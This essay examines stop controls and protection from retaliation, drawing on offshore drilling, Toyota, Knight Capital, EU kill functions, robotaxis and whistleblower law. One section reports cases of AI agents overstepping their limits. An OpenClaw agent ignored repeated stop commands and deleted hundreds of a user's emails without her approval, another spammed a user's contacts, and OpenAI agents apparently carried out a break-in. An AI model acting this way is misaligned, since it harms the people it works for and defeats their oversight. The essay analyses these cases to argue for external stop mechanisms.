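American rules on offshore drilling are much clearer about who may stop work and who may restart it. In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers and caused an enormous oil spill. The US government then required offshore operators to adopt safety management programmes. A further rule, published in the Federal Register (2013), added stop-work authority and gave operators until June 2014 to comply.

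Section 250.1930 of Title 30 of the Code of Federal Regulations, in eCFR's *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)*, gives all personnel, including contractors' staff, the authority and responsibility to stop work that creates an imminent risk, "without fear of reprisal". Suppose Dana, a contractor's welder, smells gas while another crew prepares to cut a pipe. If she tells the crew to stop, they must comply immediately, even if they think she is wrong. The person in charge of the job makes sure the work stops in an orderly and safe way, which might mean closing a valve first.

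An imminent risk is anything in the workplace that could reasonably be expected to cause death, serious physical harm or significant environmental harm. Dana can therefore act to protect other people or the sea, not just herself. She can also halt the whole job, which Owen in the rail yard can't do.

Neither Dana nor the crew's supervisor can restart the work unless one of them holds what the rule calls ultimate work authority. One person on each facility holds this authority and makes the final decisions about its operations. Before work resumes, that person must determine that the danger does not exist or has passed. The operator must have the decision to resume put in writing as soon as practicable. Everyone must always know who holds the authority. If several facilities work together, the operator must name one person to hold it for the whole operation.

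The energy lawyer Hurwitz writes in *Offshore* magazine that one could argue for letting the immediate supervisor restart the work, since the same person oversaw the shutdown. Hurwitz thinks the regulator gave the decision to someone with broader responsibilities out of caution. The supervisor is also likely to be the person most worried about falling behind schedule.

Letting anyone stop a system but only one person restart it makes sense when a mistaken stop does less harm than a mistaken restart. An hour's delay on a rig is expensive, but an explosion is far worse. In the benefits office, a long halt also hurts people, so somebody with the authority to restart the system would have to be on call at weekends.

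### Whether workers use the authority

Workers on the Deepwater Horizon had permission to stop dangerous work. Federal investigators concluded that the crew's failure to do so after several warnings contributed to the blowout. The presidential commission on the disaster reported that, in a survey about five weeks before the blowout, 46% of the crew members surveyed said that some workers feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. The survey doesn't show that fear kept anyone silent on the day. Some of the crew misread the warnings and would not have stopped work they believed was safe.

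The 2013 rule makes stop-work authority compulsory but requires little measurement of its use. The Federal Register describes a proposal that operators commission an independent, anonymous survey at least every three years, partly to find out whether stopping work had become an established habit. The regulator saw value in the idea but left it for possible future guidance or rules. Operators must keep their stop-work training records for two years, but no one can tell from them how often a trained worker saw a danger and said nothing.

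Hurwitz notes that no company complained during the consultation about disruption or about disgruntled employees misusing the authority. This could mean either that false alarms were rare or that workers seldom stopped anything.

Operators could learn more from records they already have. Suppose workers on one rig report 40 near misses in a year, and the written decisions to resume show that work stopped only twice. A manager could ask what happened in the other 38 cases. In some, the danger will have passed before anyone could react, but in others a worker may have seen the problem in time and decided that a stop would cause too much trouble. Whether people dare to stop work depends largely on what they expect to happen to them afterwards, but also on how much disruption they would cause.

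### Toyota's two-stage cord

Toyota's assembly lines reduce that disruption by letting workers call for help before the line stops. A worker who notices a problem, such as a crooked door, pulls a cord that runs along the line (some plants now use buttons). This lights up a sign and plays a tune, and a team leader comes over while the line keeps moving. If the team leader solves the problem before the car reaches a fixed point at the end of the work station, a second pull cancels the call. Otherwise, the line stops at that point.

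Suppose each car spends 60 seconds at a station and the worker pulls the cord after 20. The team leader then has 40 seconds to fix the door before the line stops. If workers pull the cord 100 times in a shift and leaders solve 90 of the problems in time, the line stops ten times. At two minutes per stop, the plant loses 20 minutes. It would lose 200 if every pull stopped the line. Workers can therefore pull the cord when they only suspect a problem, since most pulls don't stop the line.

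The fixed stopping point also lets workers at other stations finish their current task, such as tightening a bolt. A controlled stop in software similarly completes the current record before halting.

The most useful feature to copy is that the line stops if nobody responds. In the benefits office, Tom could raise an alarm about the café chain. The alarm would call his supervisor and hold any changes to the forty payments. If nobody dealt with it within 15 minutes, the run would halt. Without this default, the run could continue just because the supervisor was at lunch and didn't hear about the alarm.

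This design requires time between the first sign of a problem and serious harm. Dana shouldn't wait for a team leader when she smells gas. Automated trading can leave even less time.

### Knight Capital and the kill function

On 1 August 2012, the American brokerage Knight Capital lost more than $460 million from about 45 minutes of unintended trading. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs what happened. Knight had updated its order router, the software that sends customers' orders to the markets, but a technician missed one of its eight servers. On that server, new orders activated code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A later change had disabled the part of the code that counted completed trades, so the server kept trading after filling an order.

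While processing 212 customer orders, the router generated over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In another 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own and would have to buy back.

Knight had no procedure for halting a malfunctioning router. Its technicians tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Those servers then began running the old code too, which made the problem worse. The SEC concluded that the technicians had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Without it, they had only minutes to diagnose the fault and decide whether to interrupt a business that handled about a tenth of US share trading.

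Before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read such messages. After the opening, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the monitoring screen didn't display the limit and nothing connected it to the router.

If the positions had grown at an even rate, they would have passed $2 million within the first second. No person could have reacted that fast, so the first stop would have had to be automatic, and people could then have decided whether to resume trading. Knight already used automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

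EU rules now require investment firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality". Under Article 12 of the regulation, in *Resilience of Trading Systems*, a firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all trading venues. It must also be able to tell which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, which lets it withdraw one faulty program's orders and leave the rest in place.

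The same regulation's *General Organisational Requirements* require compliance staff, who check that the firm follows the rules, either to have direct access to the kill function or to be able at all times to contact someone who does. A trader may otherwise delay using it in the hope of recovering a loss in the next few minutes.

ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), guidance from the EU's markets regulator, allows firms to use a combination of switches and procedures instead of a single button, as long as one decision can immediately withdraw all orders or any subset. For firms that do have a single button, ESMA suggests gradual procedures to limit the risk of disorderly markets. A large firm that suddenly withdraws all its orders may leave other investors with nobody to trade with.

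Exchanges provide a second stop outside the firm, which still works if a fault has disabled the firm's own controls. FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* requires exchanges to be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders when the member asks because it is technically unable to delete them, when the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after a suspension.

The Knight case strongly supports such powers, but cancelling unexecuted orders would not have been enough. The router kept sending new ones, so Knight also had to cut its connection to the market, and neither step would have reversed the completed trades. Acting sooner would have helped most. If the loss had grown evenly, disconnecting after five minutes would have limited it to about $51 million, though this figure is rough because the real loss depended on how prices moved and how Knight got rid of the shares.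 But a kill function achieves little unless the firm has decided in advance what should trigger it.

### Driverless cars and emergency services

The stops at Knight and on the rig belong to people inside the organisation. But a driverless car that stops in a dangerous place on a public road can block an ambulance whose crew has no connection with the company. NBC Palm Springs' *Robotaxis Can't Run from the Law* (2026) reports that California's new rules followed incidents in which robotaxis stalled in busy intersections and obstructed emergency vehicles.

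California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted the rules in *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* in April 2026, and the emergency provisions took effect on 1 July. The rules apply to highly automated vehicles weighing less than 10,001 pounds when loaded. If one of these vehicles blocks the entrance to a burning building, a firefighter can telephone a dedicated emergency line or speak through a two-way device near the vehicle. Either way, someone who can see the vehicle's situation must respond within 30 seconds.

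The company's remote staff must be able to immobilise the car, move it as the firefighter directs or let the firefighter move it. If the car has an override system, police and firefighters must be able to use it to immobilise or move the car themselves, and the company must train them. Being able to move the car matters as much as being able to stop it. Thirty seconds is a long time in an emergency, since an ambulance at 30 miles an hour covers a quarter of a mile in that time.

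Emergency officials can also clear a whole area by sending the company an "emergency geofencing message", which identifies the place by its address, coordinates or another usual description. Under California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, these officials include dispatchers, police officers, firefighters and paramedics. The company must instruct its fleet within two minutes to leave or avoid the area, though a car stuck behind a fire engine may take longer to leave. The officials decide how long the area stays closed.

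California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says that a company that violates the rules may have its permit restricted or suspended. These penalties come too late to help the crew waiting outside the building.

Passengers have less control than firefighters. The DMV defines a passenger as someone with no role in operating the car while it drives itself. A company running cars without drivers must give passengers a way to talk to remote staff if a failure endangers them or other road users. The requirements for such cars do not include a stop button for passengers, though companies may provide one. Waymo, for instance, lets riders ask the car to pull over, and the car looks for a suitable place.

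If the stop button in a driverless car makes it pull over at the next safe place, a passenger who feels ill on a bridge may have to wait until the car has crossed it. This is still safer than cutting the power in a fast lane. But if the car is driving towards floodwater, the passenger needs it to brake immediately. One button cannot serve both purposes well unless the car can detect which kind of stop the passenger needs.

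Pedestrians get no direct control under these rules. A stop button on the outside would help someone whose coat was caught in the door, but it would also let a stranger trap a passenger. Pedestrians can instead call the emergency number and ask the dispatcher to act, which prevents most abuse but is too slow for someone whose coat is caught.

A comparison of these stops shows that the rules say much more about triggering them than about restarting.

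| Stop | Who may trigger it | Resulting state | Time allowed | Who may restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | People assigned to oversight | "Safe state", not defined | No limit given | Not specified |
| US offshore rule | All personnel | Work halted in an orderly and safe way | Others must comply immediately | Holder of ultimate work authority |
| Toyota's cord | Workers on the line | Line halted at a fixed point | Until the car reaches that point | Team leader |
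| EU trading kill function, Article 12 | The investment firm | Unexecuted orders cancelled, completed trades unchanged | Immediate | Not specified |
| California's emergency geofencing | Emergency officials | Cars directed out of the area | Company must instruct its fleet within two minutes | Officials set how long the area stays closed |

### When an AI agent doesn't stop

AI agents are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks, such as sorting email, by running commands on a computer. The user typically gives an agent instructions in a chat window and may try to stop it there too. According to Krebs on Security (2026), this failed in February 2026 for Summer Yue, who worked on AI safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab.

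Yue had connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email. Willison (2026) reproduces her account and describes a screenshot of the conversation. She had told the agent to suggest which messages to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software shortens the earlier part of a conversation to make room for more. Compaction dropped her instruction to wait, and the agent began deleting messages.

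At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked the agent what it was doing. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 she told it to stop, and at 6:03 she wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands to delete old mail. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer it was running on. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, says the agent deleted hundreds of emails and that Yue had to intervene physically.

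Yue is an expert, was watching at the time and had a working computer within running distance. A user on a train would have lost more mail. The case shows that a capable user can recognise the problem within minutes and still have no effective way to stop the system remotely. The evidence is mainly her own account and screenshots, and it can't show how often such failures happen.

Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) describes another case, in which an OpenClaw agent sent more than 500 messages to the software engineer Chris Boyd and his wife after he gave it access to his messaging account. It also messaged some of his other contacts, bystanders who could block his number but couldn't stop the agent.

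A stop message works only if the agent receives it, interprets it correctly and acts on it. The agent may not check for new messages until it has finished a long series of commands. It may treat "don't do that" as referring to only one command, or give more weight to its original task. If each step independently worked 95% of the time, all three would work about 86% of the time. In practice, the failures are unlikely to be independent. Users most need to stop an agent when it has already lost an instruction, and an agent in that state may well mishandle the stop message too.

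Machine builders avoid this by giving the emergency stop its own safety circuit, independent of the program that runs production. For an agent, the equivalent is a control outside the model that closes the program or withdraws its permissions. Yue could have used a switch in her email account that blocked the agent from deleting anything. It would have worked from her phone, even if the agent never processed her messages.

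An outside stop can interrupt a task at a bad moment. If an agent is moving files between two disks, closing it halfway may leave some files incomplete. An outside stop can be combined with a command for the agent to stop itself, much as many Category 1 machine stops combine controlled braking with a timer that cuts the power even if the braking has failed. The user's stop command could give the agent five seconds to finish or undo its current step, after which the outside control would withdraw its access whether or not it had finished. The delay would have to be shorter for an agent that trades shares, and there should be none if each further step could do serious harm.

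The outside control must also cover anything the agent has started elsewhere. If the agent has scheduled a second deletion for midnight or handed part of the job to another agent, closing the first program won't stop either. Withdrawing access at the email account would stop both, if the account's owner can see every program that has access to it. As with a machine, releasing the stop shouldn't restart the agent. The user should have to restore the agent's access deliberately, after checking which old instructions it still has.

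## Protection from retaliation

A stop control is useful only if the people near it are willing to use it. Suppose Dana, a contractor's welder on an offshore rig, hears a pump vibrating and thinks there is a 5% chance that it will fail and do $1,000,000 of damage. Stopping work to inspect the pump would cost $20,000 and prevent an expected loss of $50,000, so stopping is worthwhile.

But most of that $50,000 belongs to other people. Dana's own share is perhaps $500 of a safety bonus. If she sees a 10% chance that stopping the job will cost her $30,000 in lost work, her expected penalty is $3,000, so she stays silent. More generally, a stop is worth making if:

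**probability of harm × size of harm > total cost of the stop**

Someone who considers only their own interests will make it only if:

**own benefit > own cost + (probability of a penalty × size of the penalty)**

The example sets Dana's own cost at zero, though she may dread the crew's reaction if the pump turns out to be fine. She would speak up only if the chance of a penalty fell below 1 in 60, the penalty fell below $5,000, or her gain rose above $3,000.

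Real people are less selfish than those in this calculation. Adam Hart, the nurse who refused to start the fluids, had little to gain personally by arguing. But the calculation explains how a crew of decent people can fail to act on a warning, and it shows which numbers the law can change.

Removing every personal risk from calling for a stop could lead to too many stops. If the chance of failure were 1%, the stop would cost twice the expected loss, but Dana might still call for it because someone else would pay. The usual compromise is to protect people who make sincere mistakes and let employers discipline those who make dishonest claims.

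### Articles 22 and 23 of the Platform Work Directive

Marta, the courier in Estonia, wins her appeal and gets her account back. A month later the platform ends her contract, and she suspects the appeal is the reason.

Article 22 of the directive requires countries to protect couriers and their representatives from adverse treatment after a complaint to the platform or a legal case to enforce the directive. Article 23 prohibits dismissing someone, terminating their contract or taking equivalent action because they used their rights. It also prohibits preparing for these actions, so a manager who draws up a list of complainants to remove has already broken the rule. By contrast, BMWED (2023), the union of American railway track maintenance workers, warns its officers that a worker has no case until the railway has actually retaliated.

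Self-employed couriers have the same protection. Couriers who count as business users apparently have it too, because the directive excludes them only from the Article 11 right to a review.

A ban on retaliation changes a manager's behaviour only if somebody might prove that the manager broke it. Marta can ask for the platform's grounds for ending her contract, and the platform must give them in writing without undue delay. She might then show a court that the platform ended her contract nine days after she asked for compensation, while couriers with similar delivery records kept theirs. If the facts she shows suggest retaliation, the platform has to prove that it had another reason. If the evidence on that reason is evenly balanced, Marta wins.

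This shift in the burden of proof applies only to dismissal, termination and equivalent action. If the platform retaliates by giving Marta a worse schedule, Article 22 still forbids it, but the directive leaves the burden of proof to national law. Countries need not shift the burden where the court investigates the facts itself.

Neither article requires the complaint to have been correct, which is important for warnings about risk. If Dana is right that the pump has a 5% chance of failing, it will still work 19 times out of 20, and a law that protected only warnings followed by a failure would leave her unprotected each of those times. The good-faith standard on American railways avoids this problem. The directive doesn't mention good faith, so national lawmakers must decide how to treat a complaint that the courier knew was false.

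The directive also doesn't require interim reinstatement, which, like a stay, would suspend the dismissal and return Marta to work while the court decides. This reduces the harm from retaliation. Without it, a worker who wins after 15 months without wages may already have lost her home. Employers object that they may have to take back somebody they dismissed for good reason, and a small firm may find that hard to manage.

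Employers also weigh the damages they might have to pay. Suppose one in five workers who suffer retaliation files a claim, and one in four who file wins $30,000. The employer expects to pay $1,500 per act of retaliation, which it may consider cheap. If each winner also received $250,000 in punitive damages, the expected cost would be $14,000. The directive requires adequate compensation and dissuasive penalties but leaves the amounts to national law.

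Confidentiality makes a penalty less likely because the manager doesn't know whom to punish. It doesn't help Marta, whose appeal concerns her own account, and it can fail even when nobody reveals a name. OSHA's *Investigator’s Desk Aid to the Occupational Safety and Health Act (OSH Act)*, guidance from the US workplace safety agency, describes a hypothetical case in which a factory manager learns of an anonymous complaint about protective equipment in the welding area. The manager fires the factory's only welder the next day. The law may protect the welder even if he never complained, because the manager believed that he had.

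Tom, who holds back the stop letters, isn't a platform worker, but the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive may help him. It covers people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields, including data protection. If Tom reports that the fraud model unlawfully processes claimants' data and then suffers any detriment at work, a court must presume retaliation until his employer proves otherwise. That goes further than the Platform Work Directive, which shifts the burden of proof only for dismissal and its equivalents. But the Whistleblower Directive protects only reporting, so Tom would still need some other right to refuse to post the letters.

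### Protection for the reviewers

Reviewers who overrule the software can annoy the same managers that complainants do. Article 10(2) of the Platform Work Directive therefore protects the staff who oversee and evaluate automated decisions from dismissal, discipline "and other adverse treatment" for doing their job. If Kadri evaluates suspensions at Marta's platform and overturns 60 in a month, the platform is not allowed to fire her for it, and cancelling her bonus would presumably count as adverse treatment.

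Kadri would have more trouble than Marta proving retaliation. Articles 22 and 23 protect people who perform platform work and their representatives, but Kadri is an office employee. Unless national law gives her a right similar to the one in Article 23, she can't make the platform give written grounds or bear the burden of proof.

Article 10(2) protects people with "the function of oversight and evaluation", which may not include the employee who decides whether to suspend Marta or the one who answers her request for a review. In that case, a platform could discipline the employee for reinstating too many couriers. National lawmakers could close this gap by extending the protection to everyone who can change an automated decision.

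### American railway and workplace law

Owen, the conductor who refused to push rail cars without anyone watching the track, has one of the stronger American protections. Under 49 USC 20109, reproduced in OSHA's *Federal Railroad Safety Act (FRSA)*, a railway may not dismiss, demote, suspend, reprimand or otherwise discriminate against him for refusing in good faith to break a federal safety rule. The ban also applies to the railway's contractors and its individual managers.

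Suppose no rule forbids the order and Owen refuses only because it seems dangerous. To be protected, he must have had no reasonable alternative, and he must meet much the same strict test of danger as the Whirlpool workers who refused to step onto the wire screen. To be protected for reporting a hazard, he needs only good faith.

Suppose the railway dismisses Owen after his refusal and points out that he was late twice that month. Owen has to show that his refusal contributed to the dismissal, but it doesn't have to be the only reason. The railway then escapes liability only if it proves by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him even if he hadn't refused. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the US Supreme Court considered a financial whistleblowing law with the same rules of proof and held that an employee suing under it doesn't have to prove retaliatory intent.

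Most other private-sector workers who complain about dangers at work have to rely on section 11(c) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act. A worker in Owen's place would have to show that the employer would not have dismissed them without the protected complaint or refusal, so two late arrivals could defeat the claim. If OSHA finds retaliation, only the Secretary of Labor can take the employer to court. The section does not cover state or local government employees, though some states have equivalent laws for them. The Government Accountability Project, which campaigns for whistleblowers, called section 11(c) a "cardboard shield", and a former head of OSHA told the Senate HELP Committee that it was "badly in need of modernization".

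Section 11(c) may be broader than the railway law in protecting workers who talk to the press. OSHA treats telling journalists about an unsafe workplace as protected, but BMWED warns railway workers that the railway law doesn't protect them if they go to the news media.

Workers in the nuclear industry have a separate statute, which resembles the railway law.

| | Platform Work Directive | US railway workers | Section 11(c) | US nuclear workers |
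|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to complain | Left to national law | 180 days | 30 days | 180 days |
| Link to prove | Facts suggesting retaliation, for dismissal or its equivalent | The protected act contributed | The penalty would not have happened otherwise | The protected act contributed |
| Employer's burden afterwards | Prove another ground | Clear and convincing evidence | None | Clear and convincing evidence |
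| Reinstatement before a final decision | Not required | Yes | No | After a hearing |
| Worker's own access to court | Yes | If no final decision after 210 days | No | If no final decision after a year |

A railway worker who wins a retaliation case gets the job back with the same seniority, back pay with interest, compensation and legal costs, and possibly punitive damages of up to $250,000. No employment contract can waive these rights. The Transportation Department generally may not reveal the name of an employee who reports a violation without the employee's written consent, although it must give the name to the Attorney General if it refers the case for enforcement. In a retaliation case, however, BMWED advises its officers that the names and statements of witnesses may not stay confidential.

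Dana has less protection than this. The offshore rule has no procedure of its own for recovering a lost job. Because she works for a contractor, the operator can also easily punish her quietly by asking her firm to send a different welder next time.

### Safety-conscious workplaces in the nuclear industry

The statutes above mostly help an individual worker after the retaliation has happened. Under 10 CFR 50.7, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can also fine a plant operator that punishes someone for raising a safety concern, or revoke its licence, regardless of what the worker recovers separately.

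In 1996 the commission published a policy on the "safety-conscious work environment", where employees can take concerns to managers and to the NRC without fear of retaliation. The policy sets expectations and is not a binding rule, but the NRC can respond to signs of fear before any worker has won a retaliation case. In March 2016 it wrote to the Tennessee Valley Authority about a "chilled" work environment among operators at the Watts Bar plant and asked how the company would correct it.

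This approach lowers the expected penalty for everyone in a control room, including people who would never sue. It depends on finding out what people fear, which complaint records don't show. A benefits office could ask its caseworkers anonymously whether they would hold back a batch of letters they believed to be wrong, and compare answers across teams. If 80% of one team say they would but only 30% of another do, somebody should look at how the second team's supervisor treats objections. Frightened staff may also distrust the survey.

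### The OpenAI dismissals

Even when the rules of proof favour the worker, a court must still decide why the employer acted. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, the company cited a "breach of trust", while the researchers accused it of putting corporate interests before safety. OpenAI said in a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

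Scripps News quotes Korbak as saying the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, an independent evaluator it had brought in to investigate a break-in by its AI agents. He said talking to METR was his job. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Hindustan Times article carrying the Wall Street Journal's account, reports that security staff examined the researchers' phones and found that some had used disappearing messages. The researchers said they never received a written explanation of what information they had mishandled.

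Outsiders cannot settle this from the two statements. Both sides could be partly right, since an employer may enforce a genuine confidentiality rule more strictly against its critics. The best evidence would be how OpenAI treated other employees who shared similar material. Under Article 23, a platform would at least have to give its grounds in writing, and a court could then test them.

### How the American laws perform

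The table combines OSHA's published outcomes of retaliation investigations for fiscal years 2018 to 2023. "Upheld" means OSHA found retaliation, and "moved to court" means the worker used the right to sue instead of waiting for a final decision.

| Law | Outcomes | Upheld | Settled | Dismissed | Moved to court | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 11(c) | 12,957 | 0.8% | 26.6% | 53.8% | 0% | 18.9% |
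| Railways | 1,318 | 1.5% | 12.7% | 67.9% | 9.3% | 8.6% |
| Nuclear | 159 | 1.3% | 27.0% | 57.2% | 3.8% | 10.7% |

Workers rarely get a finding in their favour, and most who get anything get it through a settlement. The figures don't show whether a settlement gave the worker a job and full back pay or a small cheque to end the matter.

Among railway workers' cases, 14% were upheld or settled, compared with 27% under the weaker section 11(c). This does not show that the stronger law protects people less, because its better remedies may attract weaker cases, railways may fight harder when more money is at stake, and some workers with good cases move to federal court, whose outcomes OSHA's table leaves out. The figures also do not show how many of the dismissed complaints deserved to succeed.

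OSHA also screens out many complaints before it investigates. According to its 2027 budget request, it received 14,125 complaints in fiscal 2025 and opened 3,352 cases, or about 24%. Some of the other complaints fell outside its jurisdiction.

Delay is a long-standing problem. Investigators are supposed to finish a section 11(c) case within 90 days, but in early 2020 closing a case took 279 days on average, according to Law360's *Key OSHA Virus Whistleblower Insights From Watchdog Audit*. The Department of Labor's Office of Inspector General (2021) examined one OSHA region and found that 88% of the sampled cases exceeded the legal limit, by 634 days on average. Investigators there had about twice the national average caseload, so other regions were probably faster.

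OSHA has since cut its backlog. Open cases were 151 days old on average in fiscal 2025, down from more than 180 a year earlier. Because those cases are still undecided, a worker who files today can't expect an answer within 151 days. OSHA warns that a large backlog could deter workers from reporting hazards. It has proposed sending every retaliation case outside section 11(c), including those from railways and nuclear plants, to a new civil rights office so that OSHA can concentrate on workplace safety.

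Individual railway cases show how much workers can have at stake and how long they may wait. BLET (2025), the train drivers' union, reports that OSHA ordered Union Pacific to reinstate an engineer it had dismissed after a report of a work injury and to pay more than $300,000. Bloomberg Law's *Railway Operator Illegally Suspended Whistleblower, OSHA Says* (2026) reports that in May 2026 OSHA announced its finding that a railway had unlawfully suspended a worker who reported a minor collision that happened in August 2024. BMWED tells its officers that virtually all complaints filed without a lawyer fail. The union gives no figures, but an unrepresented worker could easily file late or describe the wrong kind of protected act.

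We can apply these results to Dana's calculation. If the law did nothing to deter her employer but repaid her full $30,000 whenever she won, she would need more than an 83% chance of winning before speaking up made sense. Compensation after the event is therefore unlikely to persuade her. Deterrence could persuade her. If the law cut the chance of retaliation from 10% to 1.5%, her expected penalty would be $450, and she would stop the job without counting on any compensation. But nobody records the penalties that managers considered and decided against, so the complaint statistics can't show whether deterrence works.

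Surveys, such as the one of the Deepwater Horizon crew, measure fear more directly. The US Merit Systems Protection Board, which protects federal civil servants, surveyed them in 1992 and 2010. Both times, about a third of those who thought they had been identified as having reported wrongdoing said they had suffered reprisals or threats. People can mistake an ordinary bad decision for a reprisal, but their colleagues decide whether to speak up based on what they believe happened.

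### Customers, patients, tenants and claimants

People who are not employees can suffer retaliation too. A clinic can give a patient who complains a later appointment, and a landlord can decline to renew a lease. They weigh the risk differently, because someone who appeals their own case keeps most of the benefit. Ruth stands to recover €2,700 of missed payments. Even if she feared a 20% chance that the office would respond with a harsher inspection costing her €5,000, appealing would still be worth the risk, because her expected loss from retaliation would be only €1,000.

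Fear of retaliation deters small disputes more than large ones. A tenant wrongly charged a €40 late fee by his landlord's software might see a 2% chance of losing his lease if he disputes it. If moving would cost €4,000, disputing the fee has an expected loss of €80, so he pays the €40. A thousand tenants might do the same, and the landlord would conclude that the software works well. Fear also discourages complaints that mainly help others. Ruth may appeal for her own money but not mention the 39 other café workers.

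The legal protections for these people are scattered, and some copy the tools of employment law:

- New York presumes that a landlord is retaliating if the landlord tries to evict a tenant within a year of a good-faith complaint about the condition of the home.
- The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate against an applicant who has in good faith used certain consumer credit rights, which include disputing an error in a credit report.
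- Federal rules give nursing home residents the right to voice grievances without reprisal.
- Private Medicaid plans may not punish a doctor who supports a patient's appeal. This matters because a patient often can't assemble the medical evidence without the doctor.

California's privacy law forbids businesses to penalise consumers for using their rights, including the new right to opt out of automated decisions. A business can't refuse service, charge more or offer worse quality because of the request. But the law allows a different price or service if the difference is reasonably related to the value of the consumer's data to the business. A lender might argue that an applicant's data is worth less if its software can't process it. Regulators would then have to decide whether the different treatment reflects the data's value or penalises the opt-out. This is harder if the lender draws an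 adverse inference from the opt-out, because it can present a higher price as its honest estimate of the risk.

Reinstatement means something different for a customer. A tenant may need the lease renewed, and a patient may need an appointment moved back to its original date. Benefits claimants are in the weakest position because, like Ruth, they have no other benefits office to go to. Her office could reduce her risk by keeping the record of her appeal, except for the corrected wage entry, from the people and models that make the next decisions about her. For a year after the appeal, it should also require someone outside the original team to approve any new inspection of her file. If she is hiding wages, the office can still inspect her file, but somebody must have a reason for doing so.

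### Retaliation by algorithm

A platform can retaliate without sending a letter or changing a contract. After her appeal, Marta keeps her account, but the app offers her fewer deliveries. A manager may have marked her as troublesome. She may also have fallen down the queue without anyone meaning to punish her, because the allocation software ranks couriers by recent activity and her two-week suspension left a gap in hers. A model could also learn from past data that couriers who complain take up more of the support staff's time, and give them less work.

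Article 22 may help Marta because it covers not only adverse treatment by the platform but also "any adverse consequences" of a complaint, which could include a lower ranking that no manager intended. She would still have to show that the complaint caused the lower ranking, with no guarantee that the burden of proof would shift to the platform. It might shift under Article 23 if the offers fell so far that the change amounted to ending her contract.

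A drop in offers is hard to distinguish from bad luck. Suppose Marta used to get 30 offers a week on average and gets 21 in the week after her appeal. If offers arrive independently at a steady rate, a week that bad or worse happens by chance about one time in 18. If she averages 21 for four weeks, the chance falls below one in a thousand. She needs about a month of data for a persuasive case. By then, an American worker whose hours fell after a safety complaint would have used nearly all of the 30 days section 11(c) allows.

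She also needs a comparison with similar couriers who did not complain, because demand may have fallen for everyone. If their offers dropped from 30 to 27, lower demand would explain three of her nine lost offers and leave six unexplained. The comparison should use offers per hour online, because she may have worked less. A union could compare 200 couriers who complained with 200 who did not, which would be much stronger evidence than one courier's figures for a month.

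For anyone to make these comparisons, the platform has to keep a log of:

- each delivery it offered, with the time and the couriers who were available;
- each available courier's ranking and the data behind it;
- the version of the software in use and any changes managers made by hand;
- the dates of complaints, suspensions and reinstatements, in a separate file that the allocation software cannot read.

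With such a log, the platform could fill the gap that the suspension left in Marta's record and rerun past allocations. If she receives 27 offers a week in the rerun instead of 21, the suspension caused the drop, and the platform should restore her ranking and pay her for the lost work. Deleting the complaint from her file would not be enough, because the software could still penalise her for the gap.

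The directive gives Marta some of the access she needs. She can get her own data and court-ordered disclosure, and representatives can get average hours and income for the whole workforce. Platforms must also give couriers a private way to contact each other and may not monitor it, so Marta can ask whether others lost work after complaining. Platforms may not use these automated systems to process data from private conversations or to predict who will exercise fundamental rights such as collective bargaining. That should prevent a platform from moving likely complainants down the queue before they complain.

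But the directive sets no minimum period for keeping allocation logs. A platform that deletes them after 30 days may have nothing left to disclose by the time a court asks. Marta should request her data as soon as her offers fall, and save her own record of the offers each week.

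## Staff, money and time for review

Even if Ruth is confident that nobody will punish her for appealing, she may lose her flat because Nadia has 300 other files to read before hers. If an office receives more appeals than its staff can hear, replies take longer every week, even when the reviewers are competent and honest.

### How many reviewers an office needs

A simple formula gives the amount of work:

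**reviewer hours = decisions × share appealed × hours per case**

Suppose a national benefits agency makes 6,000 automated decisions each working day, people appeal 7% of them, and each review takes an hour and a half. The resulting 420 appeals a day take 630 hours to review. A reviewer who spends six hours a day on files finishes four a day, so the agency needs 105 reviewers. It has 100, who finish 400 cases a day.

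Nobody is likely to notice the shortage of five reviewers at first. But the queue grows by 20 appeals a day, and after 200 working days 4,000 people are waiting, which is ten days' work for the whole staff. If the law gives the agency ten working days to reply, the next person to appeal will get a late answer. To clear the 4,000 cases in 40 working days while also hearing new ones, the agency would need 130 reviewers, far more than it would have needed to keep up.

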